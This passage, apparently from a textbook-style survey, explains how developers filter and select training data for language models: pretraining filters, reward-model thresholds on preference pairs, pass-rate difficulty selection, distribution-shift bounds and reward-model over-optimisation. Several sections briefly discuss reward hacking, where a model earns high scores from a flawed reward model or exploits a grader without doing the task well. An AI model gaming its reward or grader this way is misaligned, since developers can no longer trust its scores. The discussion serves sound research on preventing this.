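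| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages without duplicates that a quality classifier rates highly | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models from scratch on each version and on the whole sample. The models had between 15 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each combination of data and model, they did many separate runs of different lengths, and the longer runs repeated the same data. They mainly measured loss (lower is better), which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

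The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six with little computing power but the best with the most. After enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, and larger models reached this point sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the lowest loss, 3.37. The smallest model's results on the unfiltered text never caught up with those on the filtered versions, and they suggest that it never would for the first four filters.

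The researchers measured loss on three other collections, including C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Training on unfiltered data gave lower loss even on the kind of text that filters are designed to select.

The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, but even when the researchers gave it 100 million, more than RefinedWeb had, it still did worse than the whole sample and the looser filters. The experiment measures, in large part, the harm from deleting data, so a filter may well be the better choice for a developer with more good text than the model can get through in training.

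Mohri and colleagues tested the limits of this tolerance by adding two kinds of junk to the training data. The first was strings of invented words made from random letters. Large models trained with these strings did almost as well as those trained without them. The second was extra web pages with their words in random order. The 330-million-parameter model did better with these pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one, and even then it was still improving. A large model can learn something from a scrambled "The capital of France is Paris" because "France" still appears near "Paris".

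A simplified mathematical model in the paper suggests why size matters. It has to learn several unrelated tasks, some of which stand for bad data. If it has room for r patterns and the tasks need ρ, its lowest possible error, beyond unavoidable noise, is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ρ

where each σ measures the importance of one pattern, in decreasing order. A small model has to give up some patterns, and junk competes with useful text for space. Once r reaches ρ, the sum is zero and the junk costs nothing. Real language models are far more complicated, but the experiments show the same pattern.

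The researchers then compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. The larger the sample, the more training it took before unfiltered text gave better results. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through the 10-billion-token one. The researchers extended this trend to a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl and estimate that unfiltered text would give better results at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times their figure for today's largest training runs. The collection is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample they tested, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. They expect filters to remain useful until that much computing power is available.

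The experiments also cover only pretraining, not post-training. Results on three sets of easy questions broadly matched the loss results but were noisier. Nobody tested whether the models trained on all the data produced ruder text or handled African American English better. The web pages date from before 2023, so they contain little AI-written text.

### Thresholds on a reward model's score

Developers often filter preference pairs with a reward model. They may require the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one, or to score above a cut-off. This defines quality by the preferences of the people or models that labelled the reward model's training data.

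Both rules can remove sound data. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gave five extra points to every answer about poetry, its predicted preferences would stay the same. Training therefore doesn't determine how scores for poetry should compare with scores for chemistry, and a single cut-off may delete much more of one than of the other.

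Requiring the chosen answer to score higher avoids this problem but tends to remove minority preferences. In the earlier example, 30% of annotators prefer short answers. If the reward model always scores the detailed answer higher, the filter would delete every pair in which someone chose the short one, and the next reward model would be trained only on pairs in which the detailed answer was chosen.

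In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured what quality filters remove from five public preference datasets. In four of them, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The researchers' first filter kept a pair only if the chosen answer scored higher and passed a cut-off, the prompt was not very easy, and a language model had rated the prompt "good" or "excellent".

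Models trained on the filtered set did slightly better on average than those trained on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, but worse at following precise instructions and writing code. The filter also changed the balance of topics, although it had no rules about topic. Requests for information made up 48.6% of TuluDPO but 28.5% of the filtered set, and reasoning tasks fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. The paper elsewhere gives the TuluDPO figure for requests for information as 38%, so the real drop in these requests may be about half as large.

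### Cleaning preference pairs with human guidance

A reward model filters data better if people have carefully checked the examples it learned from. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, many labelled by language models, and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, annotators could use search engines and chatbots and test any code to check labels, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using some of the human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. Over eight rounds, this produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no human annotators. It used two reward models, one trained only on human-checked pairs and the other the best model from the first stage. Broadly, a pair kept its label without further checks if the model trained on human-checked pairs agreed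 with it and either the other reward model or a group of language models did too.

To test the two reward models as a filter, the researchers asked people about a random sample of the pairs. People agreed with the original label on 86% of the pairs the filter kept, and with the new label on 92% of the pairs where the filter reversed it. For a filter combining two older reward models, the figures were 71% and 60%. This is a reason to doubt ordinary reward-model filters, because people preferred the original label in about two out of five cases where the older models reversed it.

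The table shows average scores on reward-model tests after the eight rounds of the first stage.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pairs, no filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not produce a better reward model than the one the researchers started with. In a separate comparison of annotation procedures, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure and could look things up raised it by 3.2 points.

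A reward model trained on one team's decisions will tend to match the judgments of people who follow the same guidelines, so the 86% and 92% are weak evidence of how well it matches users with different preferences. However, the gains extended beyond questions with right answers. On a test of real users' preferences, the final 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, compared with 62.2 for the company's earlier model of the same size.

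### Odd text and wrong labels

Mohri and colleagues found that filtering web pages eventually hurts, while Liu and colleagues found that filtering preference pairs helps a great deal. A badly written web page is unusual, but it is still a correct example of how such pages continue. A large model can recognise the kind of page and learn from it without imitating it elsewhere. A preference pair with the wrong winner looks just like one with the right winner, so a larger model has no way to distinguish them.

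Mohri and colleagues expect this themselves. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They derive a condition for when a filter helps, which amounts to the selection formula for labels. If a share q of similar examples have the right label, and the filter keeps a share R of those and a share W of the wrong ones, then

share right after filtering = qR / (qR + (1 − q)W)

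A filter raises the share of correct labels only if it keeps a larger fraction of the correct labels than of the wrong ones, and it can improve the data little if most labels are already correct. For example, a filter that keeps 90% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones would raise the share of correct labels from 75% to 87%, but only from 97% to 98.6%.

Web text seems to support correct answers more often than it contradicts them. Researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For questions on medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones, and the ratio was higher in the three other subjects. The check was brief and covered only four subjects, and the ratio may be lower for conspiracy theories.

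Collecting more pairs doesn't correct wrong preference labels. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B but a careless process reverses a quarter of the labels at random, 70% of the labels will favour A (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%), however many pairs the lab collects.

The same 70% would appear if 30% of people really preferred B. As with disputed items, neither the labels nor a reward model's score can show whether they did, so somebody has to ask the annotators again before a filter removes the minority's choices.

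This suggests that labs should be strict about labels and more relaxed about prompts, although neither study tested that rule in post-training. The best evidence for it comes from Djuhera and colleagues. After their first filter removed many reasoning tasks and requests for information, they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs of the kinds that had become scarce. For these 3,000, they accepted prompts rated only "average" but still required a high score for the chosen answer. Adding these pairs raised the average score of each of the eight models they trained by 0.2 to 0.7 points. They didn't test adding 3,000 pairs of any other kind, so some of this small gain may come from having more data.

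## Selecting examples by difficulty and usefulness

A lab seldom trains on everything that passes review and filtering. Every attempt a model makes at a task takes computing time, and the model learns nothing from many of them. Developers therefore pick the examples they expect it to learn the most from. They can leave out a sound chemistry question because the model always answers it correctly or never does.

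### Keeping the best of several answers

In best-of-several selection, also called rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader or reward model scores them, and the lab trains the model to imitate the best one. Nobody has to write a demonstration, and the chosen answers are better than the model's average answer but still ones it can already produce.

Choosing the top-scoring answer also magnifies small biases in the scoring. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers to each prompt, and the reward model gives a tiny bonus to answers that open with a compliment. If 10% of the model's answers open that way, 57% of the chosen ones will, because that is the chance that at least one of the eight does (1 − 0.9⁸).

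For tasks with a definite answer, a lab can keep every correct attempt instead, but the set will then contain more answers to easy tasks than to hard ones. A task's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that a grader marks correct. In eight attempts, a task with a pass rate of 90% yields 7.2 correct answers on average, and one with a pass rate of 10% yields 0.8. Mistral's report *Magistral* (2025) describes training a small model on a larger model's correct answers. To correct the imbalance, the company limited the number of answers per problem and gave extra weight to problems with low pass rates. Keeping at most one answer per task would cut the nine-to-one ratio in this example to less than two to one, but tasks the larger model never solved would still be missing.

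### Keeping tasks of medium difficulty

GRPO, the training method from the section on rubrics, compares each attempt's score with its group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the average and the task has no effect on the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Scores within a group vary most when the pass rate is 50%.

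Developers run the model several times on every task and drop tasks whose pass rate falls outside a chosen range. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many have kept only tasks that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that training a model on an unfiltered set of maths problems produced almost no improvement in rewards. The team therefore kept only the problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts.

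Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's pass rate. If the true pass rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, and the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. The table shows how often three rules would keep a task.

| True pass rate | At least one success | Attempts don't all agree | One to four successes |
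|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 63.3% |
| 90% | 100% | 57.0% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 100% | 7.7% | 0% |

A lab that requires at least one success keeps tasks the model solves 50% of the time about 13 times as often as tasks it solves 1% of the time. If the lab drops every task on which the attempts all succeed or all fail, it keeps tasks with 1% and 99% success rates equally rarely. These losses differ because the model already has the skill needed for the 99% tasks but mostly lacks the skill needed for the 1% tasks.

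The hardest tasks therefore enter training last. A task with a 1% pass rate usually has to wait until training on other tasks has made the model better at it. If its pass rate rises to 10%, its chance of passing the next screening rises from 7.7% to 57%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model may fail a task eight times and still be able to solve it within 256 attempts. At a 1% pass rate, the model has a 92% chance of failing all eight attempts and the same chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

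Selecting examples by difficulty excludes tasks without a reliable grader, because nobody can calculate their pass rate. Mistral started with 699,000 maths problems and removed, among others, those that asked for a proof or had several parts, since a program could not easily check the answers. The model therefore got no practice in writing proofs, whatever their difficulty. The removals left 501,000 problems, which the difficulty filter cut to 38,000.

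Rubrics can extend pass-rate filtering to some tasks that have no single right answer. *QUBRIC* (2026) applies this filter to prompts that have rubrics, keeping those with pass rates between 20% and 50%. Training without the filter lowered the score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a chatbot test, by 6.8 points. Moving the range to 10–30% or 40–60% lowered it by about one point, and the 40–60% range did slightly better on a legal test. Filtering tasks this way does not fix gaps in their rubrics.

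### Separating hard tasks from broken ones

A task with a pass rate of zero may be very hard, or its answer key may be wrong. *P1-VL* (2026), a paper on physics olympiad problems, warns that training on malformed questions can make a model unstable or lead it to exploit the grader. The P1-VL team tried to recover some of the unsolved problems instead of dropping them all.

A second, stronger model can help to tell hard tasks from faulty ones. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, had a weak and a strong model attempt each task 16 times. They dropped tasks that the weak model solved at least 15 times and tasks that the strong model never solved. They also dropped tasks on which the weak model did better than the strong one, because the weak model had often given the same wrong answer as the answer key. Mistral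 removed problems on which most attempts gave the same answer but the key gave a different one.

These rules catch real errors, but they also limit the difficulty of the retained questions to what the strong model can answer. If the model gives an answer based on a common misconception, the filter cannot distinguish a correct key that contradicts the misconception from a wrong key.

Like the quality filters in the previous section, difficulty filters can change the balance of subjects. Cheng and colleagues' filters kept 76% of the programming tasks but only 11% of the science questions, so science's share of the set fell from 15% to 4%. The researchers had set a stricter rule for science because its data were noisier and a small model had to grade the answers. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) kept only the 5,399 of about 103,000 maths problems that were rated at least 8.5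 out of 10 for difficulty. These problems leaned towards abstract fields such as topology and away from calculus.

### Clear margins, disagreement and active learning

Developers often require a clear margin between the two answers in a preference pair, since a judge is less likely to have picked the wrong winner when the gap is large. Yu and colleagues, whose rubrics for image questions came up earlier, require the preferred answer to get full credit on nearly all essential criteria. The rejected answer must fail one essential criterion or get partial credit on at least two, and the total scores must differ by a set minimum. They keep at most four pairs per prompt, choosing those with the largest gaps, and use no answer more than twice.

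A pair can also be too easy. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more likely the model is to produce the preferred answer than the rejected one, and keeps a pair only if this difference lies within a range. The upper limit presumably removes pairs from which the model has little left to learn.

Margin rules remove most pairs in which the choice between answers is a matter of taste. In the earlier example of detailed and short answers, the scores differed by only 0.85. A lab that required a difference of two points would delete all these pairs and keep mostly those in which one answer contained an obvious mistake.

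Disagreement between models can identify useful prompts before anyone has written an answer key. Yu and colleagues had four models answer each question, kept the questions on which the models disagreed, and then sampled evenly from the original sources to preserve the balance of subjects. This method misses any mistake that all four models share. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) uses a variant based on the difference in ability between two models. It kept problems that a small model failed on all four attempts and then removed those that a stronger model couldn't solve, which cut 815,300 problems to 459,600. With only four attempts, a problem that the small model solves half the time still has a 6% chance of counting as unsolved.

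Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to decide what people should label next. The lab repeats four steps:

1. Train a model on the items labelled so far.
2. Have it predict the labels of the remaining items.
3. Send annotators the items on which its predictions are least certain.
4. Add the new labels and train again.

An annotator's verdict adds most where the model can't predict it. If a reward model gives one answer a 99% chance of winning, the annotator will usually confirm this. Labs that use active learning therefore send annotators the pairs the model is least certain about, but this misses the model's confident mistakes. If a reward model always gives longer answers a very high chance of winning, the lab will never ask annotators to compare a long, bad answer with a short, good one, and the mistake will remain. Adding some randomly chosen items to each batch guards against this.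 Combining active learning with a margin rule based on the same reward model can waste money, because the lab would pay annotators to judge close pairs and then discard them.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) come close to testing active learning for GRPO in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They asked which 10% of a set of tasks a lab should annotate if it can't afford more, and found that the tasks the model failed most often gave the largest gains. But they measured difficulty by checking the model's answers against the correct ones, which a lab wouldn't have before annotation, so it would need another measure, such as disagreement between the model's attempts.

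### What difficulty filters do to trained models

Most experiments use maths problems because programs can grade them. Cheng and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps on either all their maths problems or mainly the harder ones. Pikus and colleagues compared the hardest 10% of GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school maths problems, with a random 10%.

*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) also used GSM8K but repeatedly re-estimated each problem's difficulty during training. One group of models trained only on problems they currently solved in three to five of eight attempts. Another group moved to harder problems in stages. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of predicting which problems have a pass rate near 50%.

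The table gives the difference, in percentage points, from training without selection by difficulty.

| Experiment | Model | Tasks selected | Target tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Harder maths | MATH500 +2.8, AMC +6.3, AIME24 +5.9 | Programming: HumanEval −9.2, LiveCodeBench −0.4. Tables: HiTab −3.0, MultiHiertt +3.5 |
| Pikus and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Hardest 10% | GSM8K +4.7 | Harder maths (AIME 2025) +6.7 |
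| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Medium | GSM8K +0.05 | – |
| | | Moderately hard (2–4 successes) | GSM8K +1.5 | – |
| | | Harder (1–3 successes) | GSM8K −0.4 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Near 50% | MATH-500 +0.5 to +2.4 | – |

Only Cheng and colleagues' comparison covers other subjects. Training on harder maths improved all three maths scores, but the score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, fell from 82.3 to 73.1, dropping sharply after about 100 steps on the filtered data. The score on the harder programming test hardly changed, and one of the two scores on reading tables improved. The model seems to have lost some ability on easy tasks in other subjects. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers who want the training to carry over to other subjects use a more even mix of difficulties.

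That comparison may have depended partly on chance. When Kazakov and Javat trained one model three times on their hard maths set, changing only the random seed, its score ranged from 64% to 78%. Maths training doesn't always hurt programming. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on maths alone, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 22.7 to 38.3.

In Pikus and colleagues' experiments, training on hard tasks helped much more than training on easy ones, but only slightly more than training on randomly selected ones. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B gained 39 points from the hardest tenth of tasks, 35 from a random selection and 8 from the easiest tenth. For Llama-3.1-8B, hard tasks beat random ones by only one point. The gain on AIME 2025, a much harder competition, was one more question out of 15.

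In Li and colleagues' experiment, training only on medium-difficulty problems did not improve final accuracy. Moving on to moderately hard problems helped in all three runs, but going on to harder ones erased the gain each time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports larger benefits from keeping pass rates near the middle, with average gains over five maths tests of 4.2 points for a small model and 4.5 for a larger one. The filtered runs also overtook ordinary training in less than half as many updates. Zhou and colleagues found that most selection methods sped up training but added little to the final score. The evidence that difficulty filters save computing time is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produce a better model.

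### Small curated sets against large broad ones

Some developers go further and train on a very small set. LIMA, a 2023 project, trained a model on a small number of hand-picked demonstrations. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites LIMA and applies a similar idea to preference data. It compared word frequencies in the preferred and rejected answers of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and used the differences to pick the 5% of examples that seemed to carry the most information about preferences. In all four comparisons, Llama 3 8B got higher overall scores from a reward model when trained on this subset than when trained on the full set.

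In one of the four, the helpfulness score rose from 69.3 to 73.1 while the harmlessness score fell from 74.2 to 71.5, so the higher total hid a loss in the area where a mistake may matter most. Zhu and colleagues also changed the training objective, so the smaller set can't be credited with all the gains.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 128 competition problems, each of which it had failed 64 times. They made the problems learnable by adding part of a stronger model's solution to the prompt, and the training program revealed less of that solution as the small model improved. Without a hint, the small model solved 2.2% of such problems at least once in eight attempts. It solved 34% when given a quarter of the solution and 85% when given all of it.

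Over nine tests, this model averaged 47.3%, compared with 44.3% for one trained without hints on the full set of 2,000 problems. It did about as well as the other model on new problems of the same kind and two to three points better on two science tests, so the narrow set caused no visible loss there. But the stronger model's solutions gave it information that the other model didn't get. The researchers also needed all 2,000 problems and 128,000 attempts to identify the small set. They then dropped the problems that the stronger model failed, and some of the longest ones.

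A small set of examples suits some stages of training better than others. Mistral found that training on graded attempts benefited from a small set of clean, difficult problems. When it trained a model to imitate worked solutions, it found that variety mattered, so it added a broad range of prompts. It also made general instructions 10% of the data to preserve the model's other abilities.

A smaller dataset does not necessarily cover less. Djuhera and colleagues, whose filters appeared in the previous section, built a preference dataset with examples from all five of their source datasets. It was 30% smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on the main tests.

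### Saving compute without losing tasks for good

Suppose a lab has 10,000 tasks, and the model either always solves or always fails 6,000 of them. Five passes through the whole set, with eight attempts per task, take 400,000 attempts, and the model learns nothing from 240,000 of them. If the lab first screens every task with eight attempts and then makes the five passes through only the other 4,000, it needs 240,000 attempts in total, which is 40% fewer.

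However, the screening soon goes out of date. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 270 of the problems they tracked were of medium difficulty at the start. By the end, only 56 of those were still medium, while 104 others that had started out easier or harder had become medium. Zhou and colleagues found that existing methods for estimating difficulty began to lose accuracy after about 40 training steps.

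Retesting all 6,000 dropped tasks between passes would bring the lab's total to 432,000 attempts, more than it would have needed without any filter. Retesting a random tenth of them each time would add only 19,200 attempts and preserve most of the saving. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar compromise. After each pass, the developers drop the tasks that the model always solved or always failed, but return each of the failed ones with a probability of 10%. Tasks come back slowly under this scheme, since one whose pass rate has risen to 10% has a 5.7% chance of being returned in a given pass and solved at least once in eight attempts.

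Zhou and colleagues keep every task but most often draw those the model solves about 50% of the time, so that it still trains on easy skills and hard problems. With one setting of their formula, a task with a 1% success rate appears about a twenty-fifth as often as one with a 50% rate.

Other developers re-score the data between stages. Mistral trained a stronger model on its first filtered set, then used that model to grade the whole original collection again, because the earlier model would have rejected many hard problems as unsolvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) measured difficulty again before each of three rounds and adjusted the difficulty range used for training accordingly. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) removed the easiest tasks as the model improved, and could usually trace stalled progress to tasks that were too easy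 or effectively impossible, or to faults in the grading and data.

More attempts per task also help to recover hard tasks. In its second stage of training, *GLM-4.5* (2025) used problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts but could solve at least once in 512. All of these problems had verified answers. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts and a 92% chance in 512. The model kept improving on a maths competition test, while a version that stayed with moderately difficult problems levelled off.

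Re-scoring examples as the model improves can still leave out many of the hardest ones. Zhu and Han followed 147 problems that their model had failed 64 times each. After 1,200 steps of ordinary training on a set that included these problems, the model still failed more than three quarters of them on all eight attempts. Re-scoring would therefore have restored fewer than a quarter, and the rest needed hints or some other help.

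A dropped task can return only if the lab has stored it with a correct answer and a working grader, and if the remaining training builds the skill it requires. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other subjects readily improved maths, programming and science, but that logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables mostly needed their own training data. If a filter removes nearly all the logic puzzles, training on maths may never raise the model's pass rate on them enough to bring them back. Filtering within each subject reduces this risk. For a separate set of puzzles, Kazakov and Javat preserved the original proportions of 35 task types and set the shares of easy, medium and hard items to match the test they planned to use.

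## What gaps in the data do in situations the model has not seen

Data-labelling pipelines leave some kinds of case much rarer in the training set than in use, and leave others out altogether. A model may still handle these cases well by applying what it learned from others. There is a mathematical limit on how badly the model can do on rare cases, but none for absent cases, where the outcome depends on the model's earlier training and partly on chance.

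### A bound for rare cases

Let p(x) be how common a case x is in training, q(x) how common it is in use, and e(x) the model's chance of getting it wrong. The average error in use is the sum of q(x) × e(x) over all cases, which is the same as the sum of

(q(x) / p(x)) × p(x) × e(x)

If no case is more than C times as common in use as in training, the first factor never exceeds C, so

average error in use ≤ C × average training error

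With a training error of 1% and C = 20, the error in use is at most 20%. It reaches 20% only if all the mistakes fall on cases that became 20 times as common. Suppose radiochemistry makes up 1% of the training questions and 20% of the questions in use, and the model gets every radiochemistry question wrong and everything else right. Its error then rises from 1% in training to 20% in use. If the mistakes were spread evenly over all subjects, the error would stay at 1%.

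The selection formula gives C for the five-step pipeline in the first section. If the candidates had the same mix of cases as real use, C is the share of all candidates kept divided by the share of rare ones kept (0.548 / 0.168 ≈ 3.3). A model with a 1% training error then has an error of at most 3.3% in use. But these error rates are averages over all cases, and rare cases make up only 3.1% of the training set, so the model could fail on about a third of them and still have a 1% training error.

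The bound holds only if "training error" means the error on new examples drawn from the same mix as the training set, because a model can memorise the examples it trained on. The correct answer to a case must also be the same in training and in use, and the labels must be right.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, analyse how covariate shift affects a classical method of fitting curves to noisy data. In the simplest setting they study, the method needs roughly C times as many examples to keep the same guarantee. They also prove that another standard method is as good as any when training and use match, but not after a shift. Their theorems don't cover language models, but they are a reason not to assume that the training method that scores best on familiar data is also best for unfamiliar cases.

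### Why absent cases have no bound

If a case never occurs in training, p(x) is zero and no value of C is large enough. A model with a training error of 0% could get every absent case wrong. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the training data don't constrain the labels in such a region. Reweighting the data can give rare cases more influence, but it can't make up for absent ones.

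A model can still do well in situations missing from its training data. If a relationship is a straight line, for example, two measured points are enough to predict a third one far away. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves something similar for a transformer, the type of network behind language models, by constructing a task that had zero probability in training and showing that the trained model's error on it is negligible. The proof changes only the task and keeps everything else about the data the same, which makes it an easier case than most real changes.

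It is also hard to say what counts as absent from a text dataset. Nearly every long prompt is new if compared word for word. A dataset may contain many questions about metal salts but none about aluminium. A developer who calculates C from broad headings assumes that the model does equally well on the training cases and the real cases under each heading. That assumption fails for a heading like SmolTalk's "reasoning", which contained only mathematics.

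### Models that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

Suppose the training set contains questions about whether the white solid from a salt solution dissolves in extra sodium hydroxide, but all the questions are about zinc or magnesium salts. Two simple rules fit these data perfectly.

| Metal | Does the solid dissolve? | "Only zinc dissolves" | "All but magnesium dissolve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc (in training) | Yes | Right | Right |
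| Magnesium (in training) | No | Right | Right |
| Aluminium | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Iron | No | Right | Wrong |

One question about aluminium would distinguish the two rules, but a million more about zinc and magnesium would not. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The model a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. The researchers retrained models for images, medical records and language with different seeds. The copies scored nearly the same on ordinary tests but behaved differently on stress tests, which probe specific situations.

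D'Amour and colleagues distinguish data that don't determine how a model will behave in new situations from data that lead it to learn the wrong thing. As an example of the second problem, they cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so every well-trained copy of the program would tend to use them. Training several copies of a model can therefore help identify which problem it has. If the copies fail on different cases, the data didn't determine how to handle those cases, and adding a few well-chosen examples might fix that. If they all fail in the same way, the cause may be the data or something else the copies share.

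Reward models are underspecified too. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different seeds and turned each copy into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. The largest models trained on comparisons of chatbot answers averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these disagreements were probably near-ties, but reward models from other pretraining seeds also scored the chosen answers significantly lower than the model that chose them.

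Changing the pretraining seed made more difference than changing the seed used when learning from the comparisons. So pretraining determined a lot that the comparisons left open. Even with identical pretraining, some disagreement remains. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on one frozen model with the same data, and their scores for the same answer had an average variance above 4. This means a typical spread of about two points, which is large on the scale reward models use. Constant offsets between the layers would be harmless, but they didn't explain all of the spread.

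One remedy is to combine several reward models and lower the score when they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this worked better than any single reward model, especially when the models were pretrained with different seeds, but it couldn't remove mistakes that all the models shared. For example, chatbots still overused formulaic answer formats, and summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for general quality.

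### How optimisation finds the gaps

Training a language model on a reward model's scores creates another gap, because annotators compare answers from an early version of the language model and training then changes what it writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, describes reward hacking (getting high scores without doing the task well) as this kind of distribution shift. The harder a developer optimises, the more often the model gives answers unlike any that people compared.

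The same C can measure how far this goes if x stands for an answer. Picking the best of n answers makes any given answer at most n times as likely as before, so C is at most n. Training on the scores can shift the probabilities much more. Under the formula from the section on collecting ratings, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point, an answer can become up to e^(range of scores / β) times as likely. If the scores span one point and β is 0.1, that limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a C that large, knowing that a reward model is wrong on 1% of the original answers gives no useful bound on its error rate on the new ones.

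Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens in practice. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from most of these. The researchers then optimised a language model against the small reward models and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n selection, the gain followed

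gain = d × (α − β′d)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, and α and β′ are constants fitted to the data. They fitted this formula with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α / (2β′). If α is 1 and β′ is 0.2, for example, the peak comes when picking from about 1,400 answers. If β′ is 0.4, it comes at about 12 answers, and the gain is half as large. These constants are invented, but they show that with a somewhat worse reward model, the gain can peak at far fewer answers.

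Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models hardly beat guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was disappointing because it worked much like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Also, unlike people, the large reward model labelled without noise.

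Over-optimisation isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that choosing the top answer does no harm if the reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount. The harm depends on whether the reward model's mistakes favour particular answers that optimisation can find. Labs can also collect fresh comparisons of the model's new answers, so that the labels cover what the model now produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

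### When a developer skips the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs, without a reward model. It takes less compute than training on a reward model's scores and in theory aims at the same result. But Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs much better coverage. It is guaranteed to work only if the starting model's answers cover every answer that any trained model might give, whereas training on a reward model's scores needs coverage only of answers fairly close to the starting model's.

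The difference comes from whether the language model generates new answers during training. DPO adjusts the probabilities of answers in a fixed dataset, and an answer that nobody compared can become much more likely undetected during training. With a reward model, the language model keeps generating new answers, so the developer can measure how far they have moved from the original model's answers and penalise it. Song and colleagues added the model's own unlabelled answers to DPO to control this distance, and the hybrid did better than plain DPO on summaries and general chat.

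The weaker condition is still not easy to meet. Song and colleagues note that the average distance can be small even when the probability of particular answers increases hugely. They also assume one underlying scale of preference, so the theorem doesn't cover annotators who want different things.

### InstructGPT outside its labelled data

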